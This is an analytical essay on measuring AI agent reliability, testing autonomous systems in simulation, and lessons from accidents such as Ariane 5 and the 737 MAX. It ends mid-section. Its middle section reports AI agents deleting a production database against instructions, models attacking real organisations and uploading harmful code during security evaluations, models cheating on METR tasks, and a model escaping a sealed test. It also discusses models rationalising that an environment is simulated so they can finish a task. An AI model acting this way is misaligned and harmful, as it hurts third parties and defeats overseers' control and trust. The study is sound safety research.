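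Benchmarks for agents that operate a computer also report mainly how often the agent succeeds on a single run of each task, according to *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026). A single run can't show whether the agent would succeed again if it repeated the task.

### One success or eight in a row

Suppose an agent completes task t with probability pₜ on each run, and the runs are independent. Researchers use two measures of its performance over k runs:

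- pass@k, the chance of at least one success: the average over tasks of 1 − (1 − pₜ)ᵏ
- pass^k, the chance that every run succeeds: the average over tasks of pₜᵏ

A programmer who can generate eight answers and keep the one that works needs a measure of how often at least one of eight attempts succeeds. If a company's agent will handle the same kind of request for eight customers, the company needs to know how often all eight attempts succeed. Two agents that both score 90% on single runs can have very different results over repeated runs.

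| | 90% chance on every task | Always solves 90% of tasks, never the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Single run | 90% | 90% |
| At least one success in eight runs | almost 100% | 90% |
| Success in all eight runs | 43% | 90% |

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced a stricter measure, pass^k, which is the chance that an agent completes the same task on all of k runs. GPT-4o, then one of the best models, completed fewer than half of the tasks on a single run, and its pass^8 on the shop tasks was below 25%.

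Newer data fall between the two patterns. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page from a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, describes GPT-5's results on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent always solved about a third of them, never solved another third and sometimes solved the rest. Its pass^8 on these tasks would be at least about a third, compared with 0.4% if it had a 50% chance of solving each task on every attempt.

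"Always" should be read with some caution, because METR makes only about six to eight runs per task. An agent that fails a task one time in ten would still have a 53% chance of succeeding in all six of six runs.

The most detailed study of repeated runs comes from Princeton University. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models, released between March 2024 and May 2026, five times on each task. They used 165 GAIA tasks and 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, leaving out 24 that earlier researchers had found to contain errors. If p̂ₜ is the share of runs in which an agent completes task t, their score for consistent outcomes is

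C = the average over tasks of (2p̂ₜ − 1)²

A task scores 1 for consistency (C) if all its runs have the same result, and close to 0 if about half succeed. Princeton HAL's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, a results page from the same project, gives GPT-5.2 an accuracy of 60.3% and a C of 0.795. If the agent had a 60.3% chance of success on every task, C would average only about 0.23. The actual score implies that it had mixed results on roughly 21% to 32% of tasks and the same result every time on the others, so most of its failures were repeatable. The results varied even though the researchers had turned off deliberate randomness wherever the model allowed it. Small differences in how busy servers carry out the calculations can change an agent's choices.

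Rabanser and colleagues consider repeatable failures easier to manage than occasional ones, because an operator can identify the tasks that cause them and avoid giving those tasks to the agent. The operator can do this only for tasks they have thought to test. A second attempt may succeed after an occasional failure, but that doesn't help if the first attempt deleted files.

High consistency can also be misleading, because an agent that fails every task every time gets a perfect consistency score. Rabanser and colleagues suggest this is why some models were more consistent on GAIA's harder questions. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Across all 15 models, accuracy rose substantially over about two years, while the overall reliability score, which combines consistency with two other qualities, improved only a little.

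### Rewording requests and breaking tools

Rabanser and colleagues also altered the test conditions in three ways and measured how much of its normal accuracy each agent kept. They had GPT-4o rewrite every request five times in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. They made tools time out or return errors. They changed the format of the data but not its content, for example by writing 14:00 as 2:00 PM or renaming a field from "flight_number" to "flightNumber".

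Most models coped well with broken tools and changed formats but differed widely in how they handled reworded requests. On τ-bench, GPT-5.2 lost accuracy in two of the three tests.

| Disturbance | Share of normal accuracy kept | Implied accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 60% |
| Failing tools | 100% | at least 60% |
| Changed data formats | 89% | 54% |
| Reworded requests | 87% | 53% |

The last difference amounts to about two of the 26 tasks, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. The broader pattern, that rewording hurt several models more on GAIA than on τ-bench, is more informative. Rabanser and colleagues think this is because an airline agent has few sensible actions to choose from, however the customer phrases the request. On the open web, a slight misreading can start a completely different search, and the error then grows with every step.

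The good results with broken tools are weaker evidence than they appear. The researchers set the failure rate at 20% of calls, but in their published pseudocode the test program itself retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery. All three retries fail only 10.5% of the time, so the agent would receive a failure on about 2% of calls. Roughly four out of five tasks with ten tool calls would contain no such failure. An outage lasting several hours would be a harder test.

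Some of the rewordings, by contrast, may change the request. In one printed example, from a stronger level of rewriting than the main results use, a customer's "3 checked bags" becomes "a few bags with me---three total". An agent that asks whether those bags will be checked has noticed a real ambiguity. The researchers removed very short rewrites, but they don't describe checking that each remaining one kept its meaning.

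This study doesn't test how agents handle missing information, since the rewrites are supposed to preserve every detail. A direct test would delete one necessary fact from each request and record whether the agent asks for it, looks it up or guesses. Scoring only the final database would count a lucky guess as a success.

An operator could tolerate many of these failures if the agent asked for help when it was likely to fail. Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent to rate its confidence after every task. On τ-bench, GPT-5.2 rated its confidence higher for a completed task than for a failed one in only about 57% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Recent models estimate their average success rate better than older ones, but they are not clearly better at identifying which of their GAIA answers are wrong.

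An average safety score can hide a serious problem. GPT-5.2 broke a rule, such as by charging the wrong amount, in about 5% of cases. The average severity of those violations was 0.625, on a scale where a medium violation counts as 0.5 and a high one as 1. Multiplying the two figures and subtracting the result from 1 gives a safety score of 0.97, which sounds excellent. Rabanser and colleagues therefore leave safety out of their overall reliability score. They also warn that a language model judged the violations and may have made mistakes.

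### Half the time and four times in five

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which expresses the difficulty of tasks as the time a human expert needs for them. An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours should complete about half of METR's two-hour tasks. The figure doesn't mean that it can work unattended for two hours. METR fits a curve to each agent's results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

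Here p is the predicted chance of success on a task that takes a human t minutes, h is the 50% horizon, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting p to 80% gives an 80% horizon of h × (1/4)^(1/β).

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a secondary source, lists both horizons from METR's data file as it stood on 6 October 2026. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

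| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours (3.9–11.6) | 90 minutes (52–159) | 4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes (24–109) | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) | 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours (1.6–6.7) | 6 |

Opus 4.6 has a longer 50% horizon than Gemini 3.1 Pro, while Gemini has a slightly longer 80% horizon. The intervals overlap too much to rank the two models on either measure. METR also considers any value above 16 hours unreliable, which includes the first figure for Mythos Preview. The 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, so the ratio between them has not clearly shrunk.

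Part of the gap comes from the fitted curve. METR (2026) found that occasional failures on very easy tasks flatten the curve, which lengthens the 50% horizon and shortens the 80% one. When the analyst changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the changed results were strictly better. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours. Other reasonable curves reduce recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. Applying both extremes to Opus 4.6 would still leave its 50% horizon more than three times as long as its 80% horizon.

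Many uses require much more than 80% reliability. Extending the fitted curve for Opus 4.6 to 99% gives a horizon of about 20 seconds, but the curve is a poor guide so far from the middle of the data. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because an accurate one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could change the result.

All these horizons apply to tasks that are self-contained, precisely specified and scored by a program. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) found that agents did worse on messier tasks. METR later found that performance dropped substantially when METR judged the whole piece of work instead of running an automatic check. For example, an agent can write code that passes every test but that a colleague would refuse to use. Most jobs also depend on earlier conversations and unwritten knowledge, so METR compares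 its tasks to work that a new employee or freelancer could do without that background.

Metavert reports that METR reviewed successful runs on tasks longer than eight hours and judged at least 16% of them illegitimate. Cheating made the measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% horizon useless. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it excluded those runs, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes.

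### False assumptions about the environment

In July 2025, an AI assistant from Replit, a company whose software builds and runs programs for customers, deleted a production database despite instructions not to. A production database holds the live data a business depends on. Whoever relied on the instruction assumed it would protect the data, but the assistant evidently had the technical ability to delete it.

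Rabanser and colleagues argue that systematic testing could have identified this weakness before release. They suggest checking whether a rule against deletion still holds when the tester rewords it or changes the task. The suggestion is sensible, but they didn't test Replit's product, and a few runs might have missed the weakness. If an agent breaks such a rule once in 1,000 runs, five runs of each of 26 tasks would have an 88% chance of missing it.

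In the second case, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) disclosed that three Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during tests. The models' task was to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic had told them that the environment was a simulation without internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the contractor that supplied the environment.

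One of the exercises had a further flaw, since the fictional company shared its name with a real website. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company online and attacked it instead. In another exercise, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a harmful program to a public software library, and 15 real systems ran it. An internal research model that also could not reach its target scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one. At least two of these incidents therefore needed both an open connection and a target that the model could not reach, and either condition alone might have caused no harm.

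Anthropic found the incidents by reviewing 141,006 runs. Six runs were involved, or about one in 23,500. This rate doesn't measure the chance of a break-in when the safeguards fail, because the total includes every run in which a model could have obtained internet access. Estimating that chance would require counting only the runs where the connection was open and the exercise gave the model a reason to use it. Complaints would not have revealed the problem, since the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed the intrusions.

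### Mistaken beliefs or the wrong aims

Anthropic regards the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' aims. The models had instructions to break into something and false information about where they were. On this view, they resemble the driving systems that treat a damp road as dry, because their skills and goals would have been acceptable in the conditions they assumed. Alternatively, an agent may understand the situation well enough but give too much weight to finishing the task. Goal misgeneralisation, as in the CoinRun experiment, is one way training could produce this.

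The three cases give some evidence for each explanation. The internal model had already broken in when it worked out that its target was real, but it then stopped, as we would expect if a false belief had been the cause. Mythos 5 first reasoned that uploading the program would be wrong if the internet were real. It then persuaded itself that everything was simulated, partly because the computers showed a date in 2026. A model whose training data ended earlier might well find such a date suspicious, so this could be an ordinary case of distribution shift.

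Opus 4.7's behaviour is harder to excuse. In all four runs, it eventually recognised in its written reasoning that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason. Anthropic explains in its summary that the model assumed the real company was part of the challenge, but the detailed account includes that reasoning for only two of the four runs. A model's written reasoning may also not fully explain why it acted. Anthropic warns that three incidents with different exercises are not a controlled comparison, and it is discussing an independent review with METR.

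A false belief explains other cases less well. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on METR's tasks without any comparable mistake about where it was. Earlier in July 2026, OpenAI's models had exploited an unknown software flaw to get out of a sealed test, whereas Claude used a connection that was already open. Even so, a model told to attack computers might have considered the barrier part of the exercise.

Researchers could separate the explanations by changing one thing at a time in a sealed copy of the exercise. They could tell the model truthfully which systems are in scope, or give it clear evidence halfway through that a target is real. If the attacks stop, the false belief was probably responsible. If they continue when the model can correctly state that the target is real and off limits, the problem lies in its aims. For the Replit case, researchers could similarly test whether the assistant still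 had the prohibition in its context and whether it knew that the database was live.

A model's aim of finishing its task may also bias its judgement, leading it to conclude that it is in a simulation because that lets it continue. Researchers could test this by giving models the same ambiguous evidence in two kinds of task, one that they can finish only if the environment is simulated and one that they can finish only if it is real. A model biased towards finishing would conclude that the environment is simulated more often in the first kind of task, whereas honest mistakes should be about equally common in both.

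Such experiments require the model to believe that a staged environment is real, but Mythos 5 mistook real systems for staged ones. A model that recognises the staging may behave well or badly for reasons that would not apply in real use. The behaviour being studied may also be so rare that researchers need thousands of runs to observe it, unless they can forecast it from fewer.

The remedy depends partly on whether the model has a false belief or knowingly puts the task first. Accurate instructions would help in the first case, and Anthropic thinks a clear list of permitted targets would probably have kept Claude off the internet. Such instructions would help less in the second case, which would need different training. Withholding permission to delete live data, or closing the network connection and checking that it is closed, would work in both cases.

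## Searching for failures in simulation

Removing a permission or closing a network connection guards only against failures that somebody has foreseen. To find others before release, developers run the system in a simulator, a program that imitates its surroundings, and look for conditions in which it fails. A simulated crash injures nobody, and testers can make dangerous conditions as common as they like. But a method that is good at finding ways for a system to fail may be useless for estimating how often it would fail in ordinary use, and vice versa.

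### Testing where failures are likelier

A tester needs to see about 100 failures to estimate a failure rate to within roughly 10%. If a system fails once in a million runs, that takes about 100 million randomly chosen runs. At one second per run, a single computer would need more than three years.

Importance sampling reduces the number of runs. The tester makes dangerous conditions more common than they really are, then weights each result to compensate. Let p(x) be the probability of condition x in ordinary use, q(x) its probability in the test, and f(x) the chance that the system fails in that condition. Multiplying and dividing by q(x) leaves the true failure rate P unchanged:

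P = Σ p(x) f(x) = Σ q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × f(x)

The right-hand side is an average over the conditions in the test, with each failure weighted by p(x)/q(x). To estimate P, the tester adds up the weights of the failed runs and divides by the total number of runs. Every condition in which the system can fail must have a probability above zero of appearing in the test.

Suppose the car ahead brakes hard in one run out of 10,000, and the car under test then hits it 1% of the time. If the car under test never crashes otherwise, its crash rate is one in a million runs. Now suppose the tester makes the car ahead brake hard in half the runs.

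| | Random testing | Importance sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 100 million | 20,000 |
| Runs with hard braking | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Expected crashes | 100 | 100 |
| Weight of each crash | 1 | 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002 |
| Estimated crash rate | 100/100,000,000 = one in a million | 100 × 0.0002/20,000 = one in a million |

The two estimates are about equally precise, although importance sampling used one run for every 5,000 in the random test.

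The method is much less reliable if the tester has misjudged which conditions are dangerous. Suppose the car has another fault that makes it crash once in every million runs without hard braking, so that its true crash rate is two in a million. The test contains only 10,000 such runs, so the fault has a 99% chance of never appearing. The estimate then stays at about one in a million. In the other 1% of cases, the fault appears with a weight of about 2, and the estimate jumps to about 100 in a million. The estimates are right on average, but nearly every tester would report half the true rate and see no sign of a problem.

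Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, try to keep such errors within known limits. Their program first tests conditions near the apparent boundary between safe and unsafe behaviour and draws a region around the likely failures. A share α of the later tests comes from that region, and the rest come from ordinary conditions. No weight can then exceed 1/(1 − α), which is 2 if half the tests are ordinary. After N tests, the failure rate is, with confidence 1 − β, at most

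Z + √(2V ln(2/β)/N) + 7 ln(2/β)/(3(1 − α)(N − 1))

where Z is the average of the weighted results and V is their variance.

In one trial, a simulated car followed another at distances and speeds that would be safe if it could brake at 8 metres per second squared, but it braked at only 3. It crashed in about 0.85% of cases. The upper bound on the failure rate calculated with importance sampling approached this figure much faster than a conventional bound from random tests. The gain was small for a simulated drone that had to stay within a range of heights. After a million tests, the upper bound was 1.38% with importance sampling and 1.43% with random testing, while the true rate was about 1.37%.

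Neither of these failures was rare. For much rarer failures, the last term of the formula determines how many tests are needed. At 95% confidence and with half the tests ordinary, it is about 17/N, so certifying a failure rate below one in a million would take about 17 million tests even if the system passed them all. By the 3/n rule, 3 million random tests without a failure would be enough. A sharper formula could reduce the 17 million, but not below about 6 million, because only the ordinary half of the tests can reveal failures outside the chosen region. Targeted testing can therefore estimate a rare failure rate with few tests if the tester is right about where the failures are, but proving that the tester is right takes as many ordinary tests as random testing alone.

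### An algorithm that looks for the likeliest accident

A tester who doesn't know where a system fails can use an algorithm to search for failures. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) did this for ACAS X, software that tells pilots to climb or descend when aircraft are in danger of colliding. The US Federal Aviation Administration was developing ACAS X to replace an older system, TCAS. The paper defines a failure as a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

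The search treats the encounter as a game against ACAS X:

1. The simulator places the aircraft on courses likely to bring them close together.
2. At each step, the algorithm controls the random part of the pilots' flying, such as an unexpected turn or climb.
3. It receives a reward of log p(x | s), where p(x | s) is the likelihood of manoeuvre x in situation s, according to a model of real air traffic based on radar data.
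4. At the end, it receives a fixed reward if there was a near-collision. If not, it receives a penalty equal to the closest distance between the aircraft.
5. It replays the encounter up to 2,000 times and adjusts its choices.

The logarithms along a path add up to the logarithm of the path's likelihood. The algorithm therefore searches for a near-collision and, once it has found one, for the most likely way it could happen. Before it has found any failure, the distance penalty guides the search by scoring a narrow miss better than a wide one.

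To choose between manoeuvres it has already tried, the algorithm takes the one with the highest value of

Q + c√(ln N/Nₓ)

Q is the average reward that has followed the manoeuvre so far, N is the number of visits to the situation, and Nₓ is the number of times the algorithm has tried the manoeuvre there. The square root favours manoeuvres the algorithm has seldom tried, and c sets how strongly. Lee and colleagues had ACAS X only as a finished program whose internal state they couldn't read. Their algorithm therefore picks seeds for the simulator's random-number generator instead of manoeuvres, and returns to an earlier moment by replaying the same seeds.

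The search found near-collisions in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and 25 of 100 encounters among three. In a comparison on two-aircraft encounters, random sampling found none in the same computing time. Several failures happened because the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds that the simulated pilots took to respond, so an instruction to climb sent the aircraft that was now lower towards the other one. In some three-aircraft encounters, ACAS X told all three to climb at the same rate. It coordinates aircraft in pairs, and each of the three had received conflicting messages from the others. The developers already knew about this problem, so the result shows that the search can find real flaws, but not that it can find unknown ones.

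The 18% is not a failure rate, because the encounters began on dangerous courses and the algorithm then chose the most dangerous flying it could find. In nearly six million simulated encounters drawn from a model of US air traffic, a later version of ACAS X had near-collisions in about 0.017%, roughly a thousand times less often, compared with 0.022% for TCAS. A path's likelihood doesn't give a failure rate either. Each path involves dozens of precise values, so any single path is extremely improbable, even if it belongs to a fairly common kind of accident made up of countless such paths.

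The same algorithm can compare two systems if it is rewarded for finding encounters in which one fails and the other does not. From 2,700 starting positions, it found 28 paths on which only ACAS X failed and 39 on which only TCAS failed. One of the ACAS X failures involved aircraft rapidly climbing and descending towards each other. ACAS X tends to alert later than TCAS, which avoids many unnecessary alerts but can leave too little time at such speeds. Developers could use this kind of comparison to check whether a software update has introduced new faults, even if the update makes the system safer overall.

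### Traffic trained to cause trouble

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) combines a learned search with importance sampling, so that the same tests both find crashes and estimate their rate. The simulated vehicles usually behave like the human drivers recorded in two large University of Michigan datasets. At selected moments, one vehicle near the car under test may make a dangerous manoeuvre, such as cutting in. A formula picks the vehicle and the manoeuvre by estimating the risk of a crash within about a second, and a neural network sets the probability that the vehicle makes the manoeuvre. The researchers know both this probability and the ordinary one, so they can weight each crash correctly when estimating the crash rate.

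Feng and colleagues trained the network to make the weighted estimate as precise as possible. To overcome the curse of rarity, they discarded every moment that hardly affected the chance of a crash, which left about 0.2% of the time steps in the main experiment. When the network learned from traffic that it controlled, the resulting test underestimated the crash rate. They explain that such a network can improve its training score by learning to avoid the crashes that are hardest to evaluate. They therefore used training traffic with a constant 1% chance of a dangerous manoeuvre.

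The main experiment consisted of 400-metre runs on a two-lane highway.

| | Ordinary simulated traffic | Trained traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes before weighting | one in 6.3 million runs | one in 310 runs |
| Runs needed to know the crash rate to within 30% | 190 million | 91,000 |

Crashes became about 20,000 times as common, but testing became only about 2,100 times as fast. Testing sped up less because crashes have unequal weights, so a few heavily weighted ones can dominate the estimate.

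As a check, the researchers also ran 234 million tests in ordinary simulated traffic. The weighted results agreed with these tests on the overall crash rate, the types of crash and the speed difference at impact. This is good evidence that the weighting works for the overall rate, but at one crash per 6.3 million runs, the ordinary tests would have produced only about 37 crashes, too few to compare the rarer types with much confidence.

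Feng and colleagues claim that their method makes evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. In their simulations, it was about 940 times faster for 25-kilometre trips and 1,500 to 2,400 times faster in the other settings, including a German roundabout. The 100,000 figure comes from experiments in which a real car drove round two test tracks among virtual vehicles. Estimating the crash rate took 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, compared with more than 20 million in ordinary traffic. For these experiments, however, the researchers simplified their traffic model to keep the work manageable.

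The car on the track also received the positions of the virtual vehicles by radio, so the experiment did not test whether its cameras and other sensors would have detected them. The tests varied only the shape of the road and the movements of other vehicles. Feng and colleagues suggest adding weather and other conditions later, which would require data on how often each occurs. With this method, it takes much less testing to measure how a car handles dangerous driving by others, but the method does much less to establish the car's overall safety.

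### Scenarios from language models and dashcams

Someone has to tell these search algorithms what can vary, whereas Hodge and colleagues have a language model propose the scenarios. Their system, which runs on a laptop, gives the model a description of an autonomous system, its surroundings and its safety requirements. The model writes a scenario, a second language model criticises it, and the system runs a refined version in simulation. Depending on the results, the system then generates similar scenarios or different ones. Finally, it groups the results to identify the conditions that trigger failures. Hodge and colleagues report that it finds more edge cases and hazards than baseline methods.

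A language model has general knowledge that an ordinary search algorithm lacks, so it might suggest an animal or an odd vehicle that the engineers forgot. But it doesn't supply p(x), the probability of the scenario in ordinary use. Without p(x), the tester cannot weight failures by likelihood, so a hundred failures in invented scenarios may represent a serious risk or a negligible one. The simulator also has to contain whatever the model suggests. Hodge and colleagues note that an earlier system that turns written descriptions into driving scenarios may need manual adjustments when the simulator lacks an object.

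Simulated scenarios can be built from recordings instead of invented. *Dash2Sim* (Ghosh, Pittaluga and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt 4,244 scenes from the dashcam videos of road works in the ROADWork collection. A single moving camera does not reveal the true size of a scene, so the method matches the video to Google Street View images taken at known positions. It then places the vehicles, cones and barriers in three dimensions and aligns the scene with an independent map. Testers can use the rebuilt scene to see what happens when a driving program leaves the human driver's path, which a recording cannot show.

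The researchers check each scene by replaying the human driver's path through it. The original drivers all got through without incident, so a low score probably means the reconstruction or the map is wrong. Of the 4,244 scenes, 2,201 scored above 90 out of 100 and passed. This standard is strict, since a set of difficult scenes recorded by properly equipped vehicles scores 85 on the same check. Rejecting nearly half the scenes may have removed some of the most unusual road works along with the bad reconstructions.

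Ghosh and colleagues then tested planners, the programs that choose a car's path, on the scenes that passed. The machine-learning planners had trained on a million examples of normal driving, and all the planners received perfect information about the objects around the car.

| Planner | Type | Score out of 100 | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlanTF | Learned | 17.7 | 4.3% |
| Diffusion Planner | Learned | 24.0 | 51.8% |
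| Pluto without its safety rules | Learned | 32.7 | 10.5% |
| PDM-Closed | Hand-written rules | 53.0 | 2.2% |
| Pluto with its safety rules | Combined | 57.5 | 4.7% |

Even the best planner often failed to make the lane changes that the road works required. PlanTF's low collision rate is weak evidence of safe driving, because the planner made little progress along the road. The scores depend partly on counting only the lanes on the human driver's route as open to traffic. When every lane on the map counted as open, the best planner's score rose to 68.8, but this scoring would also reward driving into a lane that the road works had closed.

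The hand-written rules did better than learning alone in conditions missing from the training data. This suggests that general rules about avoiding obstacles transfer better than habits learned from normal roads. The learned planners had seen no examples of road works, so this isn't a fair test of whether learning can handle them. The planners also had perfect information, so the results leave out the errors a real car would make in recognising a cone or a barrier.

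### Forecasting rare outputs of language models

Developers of language models may test a model on a few thousand requests before it answers billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to predict failures that are too rare to appear in the test. A model's answers to the same request vary, so it may refuse a request once and comply the next time. The researchers measure each request's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour. If the behaviour is a specific sentence, a program can calculate this chance directly from the model, even if it is one in a billion.

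The method then extrapolates from the most dangerous requests in the sample. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one request in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that, for large n, it approximately follows

−log Q(n) = C × n^(−k)

The constants C and k are estimated from the ten most dangerous requests. For example, the negative logarithm might halve each time the number of requests grows tenfold.

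| Requests | −log₁₀ Q(n) | Chance that the worst request produces the behaviour | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | one in 100 million | measured |
| 1,000 | 4 | one in 10,000 | measured |
| 10,000 | 2 | one in 100 | forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 | one in 10 | forecast |

A developer who tried each of the 1,000 test requests once would almost certainly see no failure, but the trend indicates that some request would cause a failure one time in ten.

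Rare failures also become likely over enough requests. If each of a million independent requests has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, the probability of at least one harmful answer is about 63%.

Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. About a third of their forecasts of the worst request were too low, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than ones that are too high. They also forecast how likely a model was to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions, but a model that chooses such an answer may not act that way as an agent.

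The largest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many requests as the sample, but going from thousands of tests to billions of uses is a jump of about a million times. The method also assumes that real requests resemble those in the test, and attackers who adapt to the model will try to make that assumption false. For agents, the measurements could take too long. If a task takes an hour, measuring a one-in-a-thousand chance of a dangerous action would take thousands of hours, unless researchers can reduce the action to a single output whose probability they can calculate.

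Developers can instead search directly for prompts that make a model misbehave. Jones and colleagues point out that such a search may find a failure too rare to occur in practice, or miss a common one because it covered the wrong kinds of prompt. Forecasting avoids the first problem, but it doesn't identify which future request will cause the failure.

### What the simulator leaves out

The main objection to testing in simulation is that a simulator contains only what its makers thought of. If they left out kangaroos, no search or weighting will add them. The certificates described earlier have the same limit. DNV, which employs one of Dietrich's co-authors, acknowledges in *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* that the certificates hold only if the simulator reflects the real system well enough and the assumed mix of ordinary conditions is appropriate.

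The objection is weaker when the elements are familiar and only their combination is new. The conflicting messages among three aircraft followed from the rules for pairs, so nobody had to script them. Because combinations multiply so quickly, many of the failures engineers overlook may be of this kind, and search is well suited to finding them.

Simulators can also misrepresent things their makers did consider. The simulated pilots in Lee and colleagues' study sometimes flew against an instruction for several seconds before obeying it, which real pilots rarely do. The simulator also left out the early traffic alerts that make sudden manoeuvres towards another aircraft less likely. These choices made some failures look more likely than they are. But the simulated sensors had no noise and the pilots always obeyed in the end, so the search could not find accidents that depend on a bad measurement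 or a pilot who ignores the instruction.

Replaying real events, as in *Dash2Sim*, answers part of the objection, because a camera can record a layout no engineer would have imagined. But someone must have filmed it, and the program must recognise what is in it. The replay also checks the scene only along the path the human driver took. If a planner does something else, other drivers would react, and the simulator has to model their reactions or leave them out.

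A more direct reply is to compare simulated outcomes with real ones. Feng and colleagues' check doesn't do this, since it compares one simulation with another. At the human rates that Kalra and Paddock used, a fleet would have to drive about 50 million miles to have 100 reported crashes, and 9 billion miles to have 100 deaths. A hundred events are enough to check a simulated rate to within about 10%. A company can therefore validate its simulator on common crashes, but has to assume that the simulator is equally accurate for the rare fatal ones. Even if the simulated and real totals match, the simulator may still be wrong, because it can produce too many crashes of one type and too few of another.

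After each failure in service, the developer could also check whether the simulator, as it was before the failure, could have produced it, and whether the search would have found it in its usual number of runs. If the simulator could not have produced 30 of the last 100 failures, its estimate of the failure rate would be about 30% too low, even if everything it did simulate were accurate. If that share fell as the developer added the missing objects and behaviours, the objection would be much weaker for failures of ordinary frequency, though it would still apply to those too rare to have happened yet.

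## What accident investigations found

After the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up in 1996, engineers reran its navigation software in a simulation of the flight, and it failed the same way. They could have run much the same test before the launch. Investigators can often establish such facts because they can get design documents, test records and logged data that companies seldom publish. Their reports on Ariane 5, the Boeing 737 MAX, an Uber test car and two Fords each trace a failure at least partly to an assumption about the conditions the system would meet.

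### Ariane 5: software from a slower rocket

Ariane 5, a new European rocket, first flew on 4 June 1996, carrying four research satellites. It swerved and broke up less than 40 seconds after its main engine began to ignite. An inquiry board led by the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions reported on the cause that July.

The rocket measured its motion with two identical navigation units, one of them a backup. Much of their software came from the older Ariane 4, including a routine that aligned the units before lift-off. The routine had no use in flight, but it kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off because this had once allowed the Ariane 4 launch team to restart a countdown quickly after a late hold. Ariane 5 had a different countdown and didn't need the feature. The board presumed that the engineers had kept it because they thought it unwise to change software that worked.

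The routine converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which cannot hold a value above 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity about five times as fast as Ariane 4, so the number grew too large and the conversion failed. The backup unit shut down, and the active one followed a fraction of a second later for the same reason. The main computer then treated that unit's error message as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their limits.

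The engineers had identified seven conversions that could fail in this way, but they protected only four, to keep the processor's load below 80%. They left the other three, including the one for the horizontal value, unprotected because they thought those values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. This was true of the horizontal value on Ariane 4, but the board found no evidence that anyone had checked it against Ariane 5's trajectory, which the project partners had agreed to leave out of the unit's specification.

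The designers also assumed that failures would come from random hardware faults, which can be handled by shutting down the faulty unit and switching to the other. Because the backup ran the same software, it gave no protection against a software error, and the first assumption led to the loss of the rocket.

The supplier tested the unit against its specification, which didn't include the new trajectory. In tests of the whole system, engineers replaced the units with a simulation of their output, partly because the real units had already passed their own tests. Neither set of tests therefore ran the real software on that trajectory.

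### Boeing 737 MAX: an alarm test without the alarms

Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the sea off Indonesia in October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa in March 2019. The two accidents killed 346 people. In both, a faulty sensor activated the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the aircraft's nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on its tail.

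Boeing added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). The first version was for unusual high-speed manoeuvres. It activated only when both the angle of attack and the g-force were high, and it could move the stabiliser by only 0.6 degrees. When Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, it removed the g-force condition and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight. If that sensor gave a false high reading, MCAS could push the nose down, and do so again five seconds after the pilots corrected it.

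Because Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and counteract the unwanted movement, it rated an unintended activation in normal flight as "major", a category below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". Boeing's safety process allowed a function with that rating to depend on one sensor.

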